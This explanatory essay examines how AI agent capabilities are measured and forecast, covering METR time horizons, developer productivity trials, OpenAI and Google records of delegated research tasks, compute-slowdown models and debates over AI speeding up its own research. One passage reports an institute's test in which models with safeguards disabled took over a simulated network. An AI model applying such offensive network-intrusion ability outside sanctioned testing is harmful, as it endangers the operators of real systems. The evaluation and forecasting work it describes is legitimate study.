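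The networks have no common unit of difficulty, so these results don't give a doubling time. Log-odds don't help, because they are infinite at 0% and 100%. The AI Security Institute measures the pace of progress using time horizons on a separate set of smaller security tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

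Those two models succeeded so often on the longest tasks that the institute had to limit how much text they processed to keep the horizons measurable. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both studies show a recent pace close to METR's.

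The December result is strong evidence that agents are improving on more than small, artificial security problems. But a program can easily check whether an agent has taken over a network, so the result doesn't show that agents are improving as quickly on work that needs judgment. The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9 notes that an error in the setup gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions might refuse the task.

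## AI agents in real software and research work

Researchers can also learn how AI handles messy work by studying people who use it in their jobs. These people's tasks weren't designed as tests, so they still have the unclear goals and missing context that benchmarks leave out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far AI has automated real research, and they propose metrics for tracking it. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures of this kind. METR's experiments with working programmers provided some of the earliest careful evidence.

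### METR's developer trials

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

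The developers' familiarity with their code may help reconcile this result with METR's chart. The best models of the time had 50% horizons of about an hour, based on how long tasks took contractors who were new to the code. On METR's own software issues, maintainers were five to 18 times as fast as contractors. If the developers in the trial had a similar advantage, the models' horizon was equivalent to only three to 12 minutes of the developers' work, and most of the trial's tasks were much longer.

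The models and tools in the trial are now well over a year old. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, which could have shown how fast the effect was changing. By February 2026 it had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. The intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so neither rules out a slowdown.

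The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) says METR did not conclude that the 18% was its new estimate of AI's productivity boost, although some people shared it that way. In its February update, METR (2026) called the data "an unreliable signal", mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% reported keeping some tasks out of the study for the same reason.

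In a made-up example, a developer has ten two-hour tasks. AI would cut five of them to half an hour each and make no difference to the other five, saving 7.5 hours out of 20, or 38%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up from the study, it covers 12 hours of work and finds a saving of only 1.5 hours, or 13%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which made it hard to say how long a task took. If three tasks run side by side for an hour, timing each one separately gives a total of three hours, although the developer has spent only one. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

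METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) attributes "material acceleration" to the newer models. METR is much less sure how large the speed-up was, and a passage quoted in the blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase since early 2025. The two trials therefore suggest that AI became more useful to experienced developers, but we can't calculate a growth rate from them.

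### OpenAI's records of delegated tasks

METR has been looking for ways to measure AI's effect without a control group. One way is to have an AI system analyse transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI uses a version of this on requests from its research organization, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) describes using an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that reviews coding-agent sessions for evidence of whether the coding agent completed its task. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and reports a success rate for each group. It leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

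Each of these steps can introduce errors. Nobody did the tasks by hand to time them, so the hours are estimates, as they are for many of METR's longest tasks. An AI judge can also be too generous. The Center for AI Safety's judge gave one model more than twice the success rate that human evaluators did. Tasks with clear outcomes are more likely to be ones a program could have checked, so dropping the uncertain cases brings back some of the bias towards verifiable work. If 46 of 100 clear cases were successes and another 50 were uncertain, the success rate on all 150 could be from 31% to 64%.

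OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) came out on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so the figures don't continue the graph in the September report, but they show a large improvement over seven months on work that OpenAI wanted done. They also show that agents failed to finish most half-day tasks alone, at a time when METR was measuring time horizons of about a work week.

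Counting only unaided successes makes the agents look less useful than they are. The September report found that people had intervened at least once in over half of agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was also true in March, when agents succeeded unaided on 13% of those tasks, their total success rate, including successes with human help, was more than 26%. An intervention might be rescuing an agent that had gone badly wrong, or just answering a question that the original request should have covered.

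The same distinction matters for the "automated research intern", a milestone that OpenAI announced in September. OpenAI defines this as a system that does clearly specified research under a person's direction and can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher days. An agent could meet that definition and still fail most of the half-day tasks it is given without further help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, by Udinmwen (2026), quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

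### Differences between kinds of work

OpenAI estimated that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and at 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. With METR's typical β of 0.6, an agent's success rate would fall from 79% to 25% if a task were about 16 times as long.

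Part of the difference may come from task length, because OpenAI did not limit this comparison to tasks of one duration. Monitoring may also be easier when nothing goes wrong, since the agent only has to keep watching. But both tasks are technical work inside a single AI company. If the type of task matters this much there, a single horizon for "AI research" will be a poor guide to any particular job, and one for all office work will be even worse.

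High-level planning was still a minimal share of agents' output in the September report, which sorted that output by type of activity. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). When asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

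### Usage is growing faster than success

Use of agents at OpenAI has grown much faster than the agents' success rates. In mid-August, the median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. By October, the median was $2,400, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Epoch AI's Luke Emberson, bases that estimate on the recent trend. The odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled only about every four and a half months.

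Growth in usage suggests that researchers find agents worth running, but it doesn't measure capability. The dollar value of usage rises when people switch to a more expensive model, and also when an agent runs all night without solving anything. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, and notes that this is limited evidence of the quality of the work.

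OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. But the question was hypothetical, and METR's first trial showed that experienced developers can be wrong about whether AI helps them.

### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with the model in October, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

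AI made about 12% of Google's changes alone, and people contributed to the other 88%. The 12% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because Google counted code changes of any size, while OpenAI counted tasks within a band of estimated human time. Google's 88% includes both changes that a person mostly wrote and changes that needed a single correction, so an agent could take over much more of the work within each change without affecting the share of fully automatic changes.

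Google's view may already have shifted. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu used the term to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could do much of that work without speeding up overall progress, if progress depends mainly on computing power or on decisions that people still make. But "major factor" is hard to reconcile with no significant acceleration unless something changed within weeks, though an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement.

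### Naam's comparison with the charts

Naam's critique puts these company records on the same scale as METR's chart. Naam had already questioned rapid self-improvement in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a guest essay on the economics blog Noahpinion. The November essay is more specific because OpenAI's new data made it possible to estimate a time horizon for real research tasks.

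Naam estimates models' METR horizons at 80% success from their ECI scores. The estimates are 33 times the horizons in OpenAI's records for the same models and 41 times those in Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario is further off, with ratios of 111 and 114. The estimate for the best models available on September 1 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the 80% horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

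A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a 20-month delay if horizons on real research tasks also double every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring tasks that a program can grade. OpenAI's data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they differ from METR's suite in many other ways.

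### How fast OpenAI's horizon grew

OpenAI's success rates are compatible with very different growth rates. Going from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks raises the log-odds of success by 1.05, from −1.21 to −0.16. That equals 1.05/β doublings of the horizon, where β is the amount by which log-odds fall each time task length doubles.

The table shows the result for several values of β. The last column extends the same curve to 80% success, treating the band as a single length of 2.8 hours, its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

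| β | Doublings, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 2 months | 5 minutes |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 months | 12 minutes |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 months | 28 minutes |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 8 months | 70 minutes |

With METR's usual value of 0.6, the horizon on real research tasks doubled every four months, about as fast as on METR's chart. With a value of 0.3 it grew twice as fast, and with 1.2 half as fast. The rise from 23% to 46% alone isn't enough to determine which of these rates is right.

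Naam's 12-minute estimate matches the row with β = 0.4, where the horizon doubles every 2.7 months. When β is low, success falls so gradually with task length that only very short tasks reach 80%, which makes the 80% horizon short. For the same reason, a given rise in success requires more doublings of the horizon. So if β were steady and low enough to produce Naam's estimate, progress would be faster than METR's trend, and the gap would narrow rather than widen.

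Both of Naam's claims can be true if β fell during the year, and the second band of tasks suggests that it did. Tasks of four to eight hours are one doubling longer than tasks of two to four hours. In March, the log-odds in the two bands differed by 0.69, and in October by only 0.46. Using those values of β for the two months gives these horizons:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
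| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon is now close to Naam's 12 minutes and barely grew. But the 50% horizon, calculated from the same four percentages, doubled every five months, only slightly slower than METR's recent trend. How quickly the gap with the chart widened therefore depends on the success rate used. An 80% success rate is more relevant for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, and even that is low.

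The slow growth at 80% is much less certain than the growth at 50%. None of the four percentages is above 46%, so the 80% horizon comes from extending a curve far beyond the data. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, with a doubling time of under five months. Worse performance on long tasks would then have made progress appear four times as fast, which is implausible. Naam's estimate covers a different period, from June to October, so these figures are only a rough check on it. Success rates on tasks of 5, 15 and 30 minutes would test it better.

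### Replies to Naam

One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. Anyone who uses it to estimate a time horizon has to assume that its past relationship with METR's chart still holds. At recent rates, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The conversion would have to be off by 25 points, or nearly two years of progress, to explain a 33-fold gap.

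An error that large is unlikely, because METR's own results point to a similar gap. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours, and 80% horizons have usually been about a fifth as long. That suggests an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The objection therefore barely weakens the case for the ratios of 33 and 41. It is stronger against the ratios of 133 and 177, because 26.7 hours is more than three times the eight hours suggested by METR's results. Unless some other model was far ahead of GPT-6 Astra on September 1, the conversion has probably begun to overshoot METR's measurements, which accounts for some of the widening gap.

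The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and there is some evidence for this. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude itself gave some of the ratings. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed on well-specified tasks. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that the company has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

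But Anthropic being ahead wouldn't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's work than their benchmark scores suggest. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's records with estimates for the same models. A lead for Anthropic would instead count against the claim that the records from OpenAI and Google represent the best AI now available. Naam responds by asking for data. Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and Naam calls it irresponsible that the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence from METR's report.

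The objection about impossible tasks has the largest effect on the numbers. METR tries to build tasks that a skilled person can complete, but a researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there, or to reach a speed the hardware doesn't allow. If a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds at only 80% of them, and no improvement in AI can raise the 80% horizon.

If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible in both March and October, an agent that succeeded at 46% of all tasks succeeded at 57.5% of the possible ones, and the other success rates rise by the same proportion. Repeating the calculation with only the possible tasks gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes in March and 44 minutes in October. The doubling time falls from 19 months to six. This assumption therefore removes most of the apparent stagnation but closes only a small part of the gap in horizon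 length. Nobody has published the real share of impossible tasks. OpenAI could estimate it by asking experienced researchers to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

The two sets of hours may also measure different people's time. METR's hours are mostly those of skilled people who are new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates describe someone who already knows the company's code, one OpenAI hour could correspond to many METR hours. As a rough conversion, the five- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and maintainers would reduce a 33-fold gap to about two- to seven-fold. That effect is large enough that Naam's ratios shouldn't be read as a measure of messiness alone, though a constant difference in hours would not explain a gap that keeps widening.

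### Changing delegation

Unlike benchmark tasks, which are the same for every model, the tasks in a company's records change as the models do, because people delegate what they think agents can handle. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure model improvement alone.

People now give AI agents more ambitious tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's September report describes a shift within the company towards longer, higher-level tasks. Comparing only tasks of two to four hours corrects for the change in length but not for any change in messiness, since a three-hour task can be routine or very messy.

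If researchers add harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate understates progress. In this made-up example, all the tasks take three hours:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine tasks | 30% | 60% |
| Success on hard tasks | 5% | 30% |
| Share of tasks that are hard | 10% | 50% |
| Overall success | 27.5% | 45% |

With β = 0.6, the horizon doubled 2.1 times on routine tasks and 3.5 times on hard ones, but the overall success rate implies only 1.3 doublings. In the extreme case where researchers always delegated tasks that agents complete about half the time, the success rate would stay near 50% however good the models became.

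The bias can also go the other way. Researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and how to write better instructions, and both raise the success rate without any change in the model. OpenAI's September report lists monitoring training runs among the activities that grew notably between January and August, and agents do especially well at monitoring, with a success rate of 79%, compared with 25% for serving-code tasks. About 43% of all delegated tasks would have to shift from serving code to monitoring to raise the overall rate by 23 points. Such a shift could plausibly account for part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

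Selection also affects the level. METR's follow-up trial lost the tasks on which developers most wanted to use AI, so it probably underestimated AI's benefit. OpenAI's records have the opposite problem, because researchers mostly don't delegate work they expect an agent to do badly. The 46% success rate covers only tasks that someone chose to give to an agent, and it would probably be lower on a random sample of the researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks.

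OpenAI could separate improvements in its models from changes in how researchers delegate work by rerunning old tasks. It would keep a random sample of the March requests, with the code as it was then, and give them to each new model under the same conditions. No researcher would be there to answer the agent's questions, so reruns would work best for tasks the agent has to finish alone. OpenAI would also have to keep the March tasks out of its training data, which is hard because its later code contains many of the solutions.

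## Where boosters and sceptics disagree about forecasts

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. A month later, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario forecast that AI would probably be able to replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027. The usual argument from METR's chart to a forecast like that has four premises:

1. Time horizons on METR's tasks have grown exponentially.
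2. The causes of that growth will persist.
3. The growth carries over to real work.
4. An AI with a horizon of weeks or months can do people's jobs.

Boosters and sceptics mostly agree about past growth. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay written jointly by AI 2027 authors and two of their best-known critics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, agrees that most existing benchmarks will probably saturate soon and that AI might still fail at mundane tasks. Witkin, who wrote in Transformer that METR's benchmark provides almost no information about economy-wide automation, is closer to rejecting all four premises. Naam accepts the chart as a measure of benchmark performance but denies that this performance carries over beyond benchmarks.

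### The boosters' case

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, defended extrapolation in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared reactions to AI with reactions to the early Covid pandemic, when many people looked at the small number of cases and ignored how fast it was doubling. He argued that people likewise see an agent make a silly mistake and conclude that AI will never do the job, although models from a year or two earlier could hardly attempt it.

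Schrittwieser expected the objection that METR tests only software work and answered it with GDPval, on which the best model was already close to human experts across 44 occupations. He predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one would match experts in many industries by the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts by the end of 2027.

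The pandemic comparison is a good reason to look at growth rates as well as levels. But epidemics peak, and early case numbers don't show when, so the comparison doesn't support the premise that growth will persist.

AI 2027 makes an argument that depends less on the third and fourth premises. It argues that AI only has to get good enough at AI research to speed that research up, and the better AI that results can learn other jobs, such as nursing or management, even if today's training methods can't teach them. AI research is an unusually favourable place to start because much of it is code and experiments that a program can score. The main doubt is whether AI can get good at the rest of it, such as choosing which experiments are worth running.

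Cotra points to long tasks that agents have already done when the goal was very clear. By March 2026 they had written a C compiler and ported a large game, which would take people weeks or months, though the results weren't perfect. Cotra thought agents already seemed to have horizons of more than a hundred hours on such tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) reports similar demonstrations with only moderately sophisticated scaffolding. Its title limits the claim to easy-to-verify work, where sceptics also expect AI to do best.

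### The sceptics' case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized METR's chart in *The latest AI scaling graph - and why it hardly makes sense* (2025), soon after the chart appeared. They argue that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Two tasks may take people equally long, even though one is trivial for a model and the other impossible. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks METR chose, and Marcus and Davis think it is misguided to use the chart to predict what future AI will be able to do.

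Later evidence supports the sceptics more outside software than within it, since the time a task takes a human predicts AI failure fairly well on METR's suite but not on the Remote Labor Index. Their objection is therefore strongest against applying METR's chart to office work in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI is progressing rapidly, because they disagree with boosters mainly about what happens afterwards. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products. They expect the economic effects to take decades. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adapt to AI at a similar pace. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous.

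Spending on AI is some evidence against this. *AI 2027* forecast that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion in 2025, and it reached about $20 billion, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Respondents to a separate forecasting survey underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. So customers have bought AI faster than forecasters expected. But a company can buy AI for all of its staff without reorganizing any of their jobs, and reorganizing work was the slow part of electrification.

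### How slower growth in computing power would delay horizons

Companies have trained each generation of models with far more computing power than the last, and they can't keep increasing it at the same rate forever. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's trend.

They assume that the horizon H depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when this product grows by 1%, then

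growth rate of H = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

They also assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that compute, not the number of researchers, limits how many they can run. The growth rate of A then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute for experiments. If companies split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both terms in the brackets are proportional to the growth rate of total compute. Horizons and compute both grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of horizons and double their doubling time.

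Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families (R² = 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how efficiently the developers used their compute). The line flattened a little at the top, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

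They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. With this slowdown, a 50% horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is further behind, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

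There are practical reasons to expect a slowdown even if investors remain willing to pay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a company needs to arrange investments of different sizes:

| Investment | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
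| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

If compute increases tenfold in two years, it grows 3.2-fold a year. If the next tenfold increase takes four years, it grows 1.8-fold a year, half the exponential rate. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a seven-month doubling time would then become 14 months.

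Their dates already look too late, though, because they started from the seven-month trend and METR's November 2026 horizon of about 40 hours is well above it. The table starts from 40 hours and shows when horizons would reach one work month (167 hours) and one work year (2,000 hours). In the last column, the growth rate halves at the start of 2028.

| | One work month | One work year | One work year with the slowdown |
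|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 | February 2029 |
| Doubling every 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 | May 2032 |

A compute slowdown in 2028 would come too late to affect the one-month milestone at a 50% success rate much. It would delay the work-year milestone by seven months on the fast trend and by more than two years on the slow one. The work-year dates are not reliable forecasts. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post by someone who works on METR's metric, warns against extending the trends much past one work month, because AI may by then be speeding up research and compute growth may slow around 2030.

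### Whether reinforcement learning was a one-time gain

Progress would also roughly match the slow row in the table if the faster growth since 2024 came from reinforcement learning and has now run out. *METR Time Horizons* favours that explanation. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven leaves horizons about ten times as long as they would have been. If growth then returns to the old rate, agents keep the tenfold gain, which is equivalent to about two extra years of progress at that rate.

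Companies got this gain without increasing compute any faster than before, so the post suggests that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed. That is a problem for Whitfill and colleagues' model, which ties horizon growth to compute growth. If horizon growth can speed up while compute grows at its old rate, it might also stay fast after compute growth slows. That depends on whether companies find another improvement as large as reinforcement learning, which nobody can predict by extrapolating from a chart.

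### AI that speeds up AI research

Boosters' most important reply to the limits on compute is that AI can itself find better algorithms. Cotra works out how much AI must already be helping if METR is right that progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed.

Suppose training compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, progress on algorithms rises only with the square root of labour, so improving them two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy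 ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed further. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast, and staff there informally report about 12 times.

The match between 10 and 12 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because self-reports of this kind can be badly wrong and small changes in the starting figure change the result a lot. For example, under the same calculation, a speed-up of 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, requires algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast and researchers to work about 2.6 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

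The AI 2027 team responded to METR's assessment within days, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In August, their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. They now read METR's report as implying about that much, which they say is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

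The forecasters arrived at 2027 by extending several trends. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is automated give late 2027, and staff reports of their own speed-up give mid-2028. These estimates are less independent than they seem, since most rely on information from Anthropic. The forecasters say the heavily redacted METR report influenced them most.

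Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But a bottleneck can go unnoticed until research is fast enough to run into it, so seeing none at twice the old speed is limited evidence that there would be none at ten times the old speed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to calculate whether the acceleration could sustain itself with no additional compute or human researchers. The share of research tasks that AI can do would have to grow quickly, or the tasks left to humans would slow down the whole process. The amount of research AI does per unit of compute would also have to grow quickly, or the company would be spreading a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks.

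For each of these, Tadepalli estimates a return, which is how many times the quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above one:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Research per unit of compute | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both were high enough in 49% of simulations. Research per unit of compute was the lower of the two in 80% of them, and published estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten.

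The first row of this calculation relies on METR's chart, because Tadepalli uses growth in horizons to estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks. If horizons on real research grew half as fast as METR's, the central estimate would fall to about 1.7, which is still above one. So on these figures, a self-sustaining acceleration would still be possible even if horizons grew considerably more slowly on real research than on METR's tasks.

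The two models disagree mainly because they leave out different things. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the only limit on finding better algorithms, so in their model AI systems that do research can't cause a takeoff. Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs those systems, so a shortage of compute for experiments can't prevent a takeoff. A longer METR chart wouldn't show which limit is the real one, because that depends on how AI research works.

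### How past forecasts have done

AI 2027, published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The actual best was 74.5%. By the end of the year it was still 81%, while respondents to the forecasting survey had expected 88%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded all of their scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A July 2026 update raised this to about 75%. Because they were grading their own work, they had some freedom in how to combine the results. They averaged over categories, which they thought was the better measure, although averaging over individual predictions would have raised the original figure to 75%.

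Their forecast for time horizons is harder to grade because the graph they published contained an error. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the curve they say they intended, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published. Readers in 2025 could judge only the published curve, so the public forecast overestimated the pace of growth.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast for time horizons was too slow, and the March forecast that replaced it now looks too fast. Redwood Research's projection of a doubling about every 170 days was also too slow, since starting from GPT-5's horizon it gives a horizon of about 24 hours in November 2026.

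The sceptics have made fewer forecasts with a number and a date. In January 2025, Marcus predicted that companies would hype AI agents all year but that agents would remain far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses. That was largely right. Agents failed nearly every project on the Remote Labor Index that October, and Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that general-purpose agents had struggled to find users. Coding agents became very popular, but because Marcus allowed for exceptions in very narrow uses, it is hard to say whether they count against his forecast.

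*METR Time Horizons* made a more exact prediction of slower progress early in 2026, although its author expects very capable AI fairly soon. One projection of this slowdown had the doubling time returning to seven months by the end of 2026. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for November, so that projection has almost certainly failed, but a return to seven months in 2027 is still possible.

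| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Too fast: 74.5% |
| Redwood Research, August 2025 | About 24 hours by November 2026 | Too slow: about 40 |
| Schrittwieser, September 2025 | Eight-hour tasks by mid-2026 | Right at 50% success: about 12 hours in February |
| Schrittwieser, September 2025 | Expert level in many industries by the end of 2026 | Right on GDPval, wrong on the Remote Labor Index |
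| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Too slow: about 40 by November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Probably too fast |
| Marcus, January 2025 | Agents unreliable in 2025 outside narrow uses | Largely right, but vague |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Slowdown in 2026 or 2027 | No clear sign yet |

Schrittwieser's predictions did well, but how well depends on how their wording is interpreted. Most people wouldn't leave an agent alone for a day if it succeeded at only half of all eight-hour tasks, and 80% horizons were still far below eight hours in mid-2026. Whether the second prediction came true depends entirely on which benchmark is used.

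Nearly all the numerical forecasts are about benchmarks. They test whether the trend will last another year, and on time horizons the people who expected a slower pace have mostly been wrong. But sceptics mostly doubt that growth carries over to real work or that long horizons let AI replace employees, and the forecasts hardly test either claim. Narayanan and Kapoor's decades-long forecast can't be proved wrong for many years. It would be easier to check if they also said how much automation by 2028 would change their minds.

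### From a time horizon to a job

METR says in its FAQ that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its reasons are that the contractors lacked context, the chart covers a narrow range of fields, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score.

These reasons apply equally to a horizon of 40 or 167 hours. A longer horizon makes up for the contractor's lack of context if the difference is a constant factor, but the tasks still don't involve working with colleagues, and they still test skills in fields like cybersecurity rather than nursing.

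Reliability is a further problem even when the tasks match the job. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours is given a week's work of ten four-hour tasks. With METR's typical slope (β = 0.6), it succeeds at each task 88% of the time. If the results are independent, it gets all ten right in only 28% of weeks. Somebody has to find any failed tasks, which is easy if a test fails and hard if the mistake is a bad decision. If the agent's horizon on this kind of work is only five hours, it succeeds at 55% of the tasks, and checking them may take as long as doing them.

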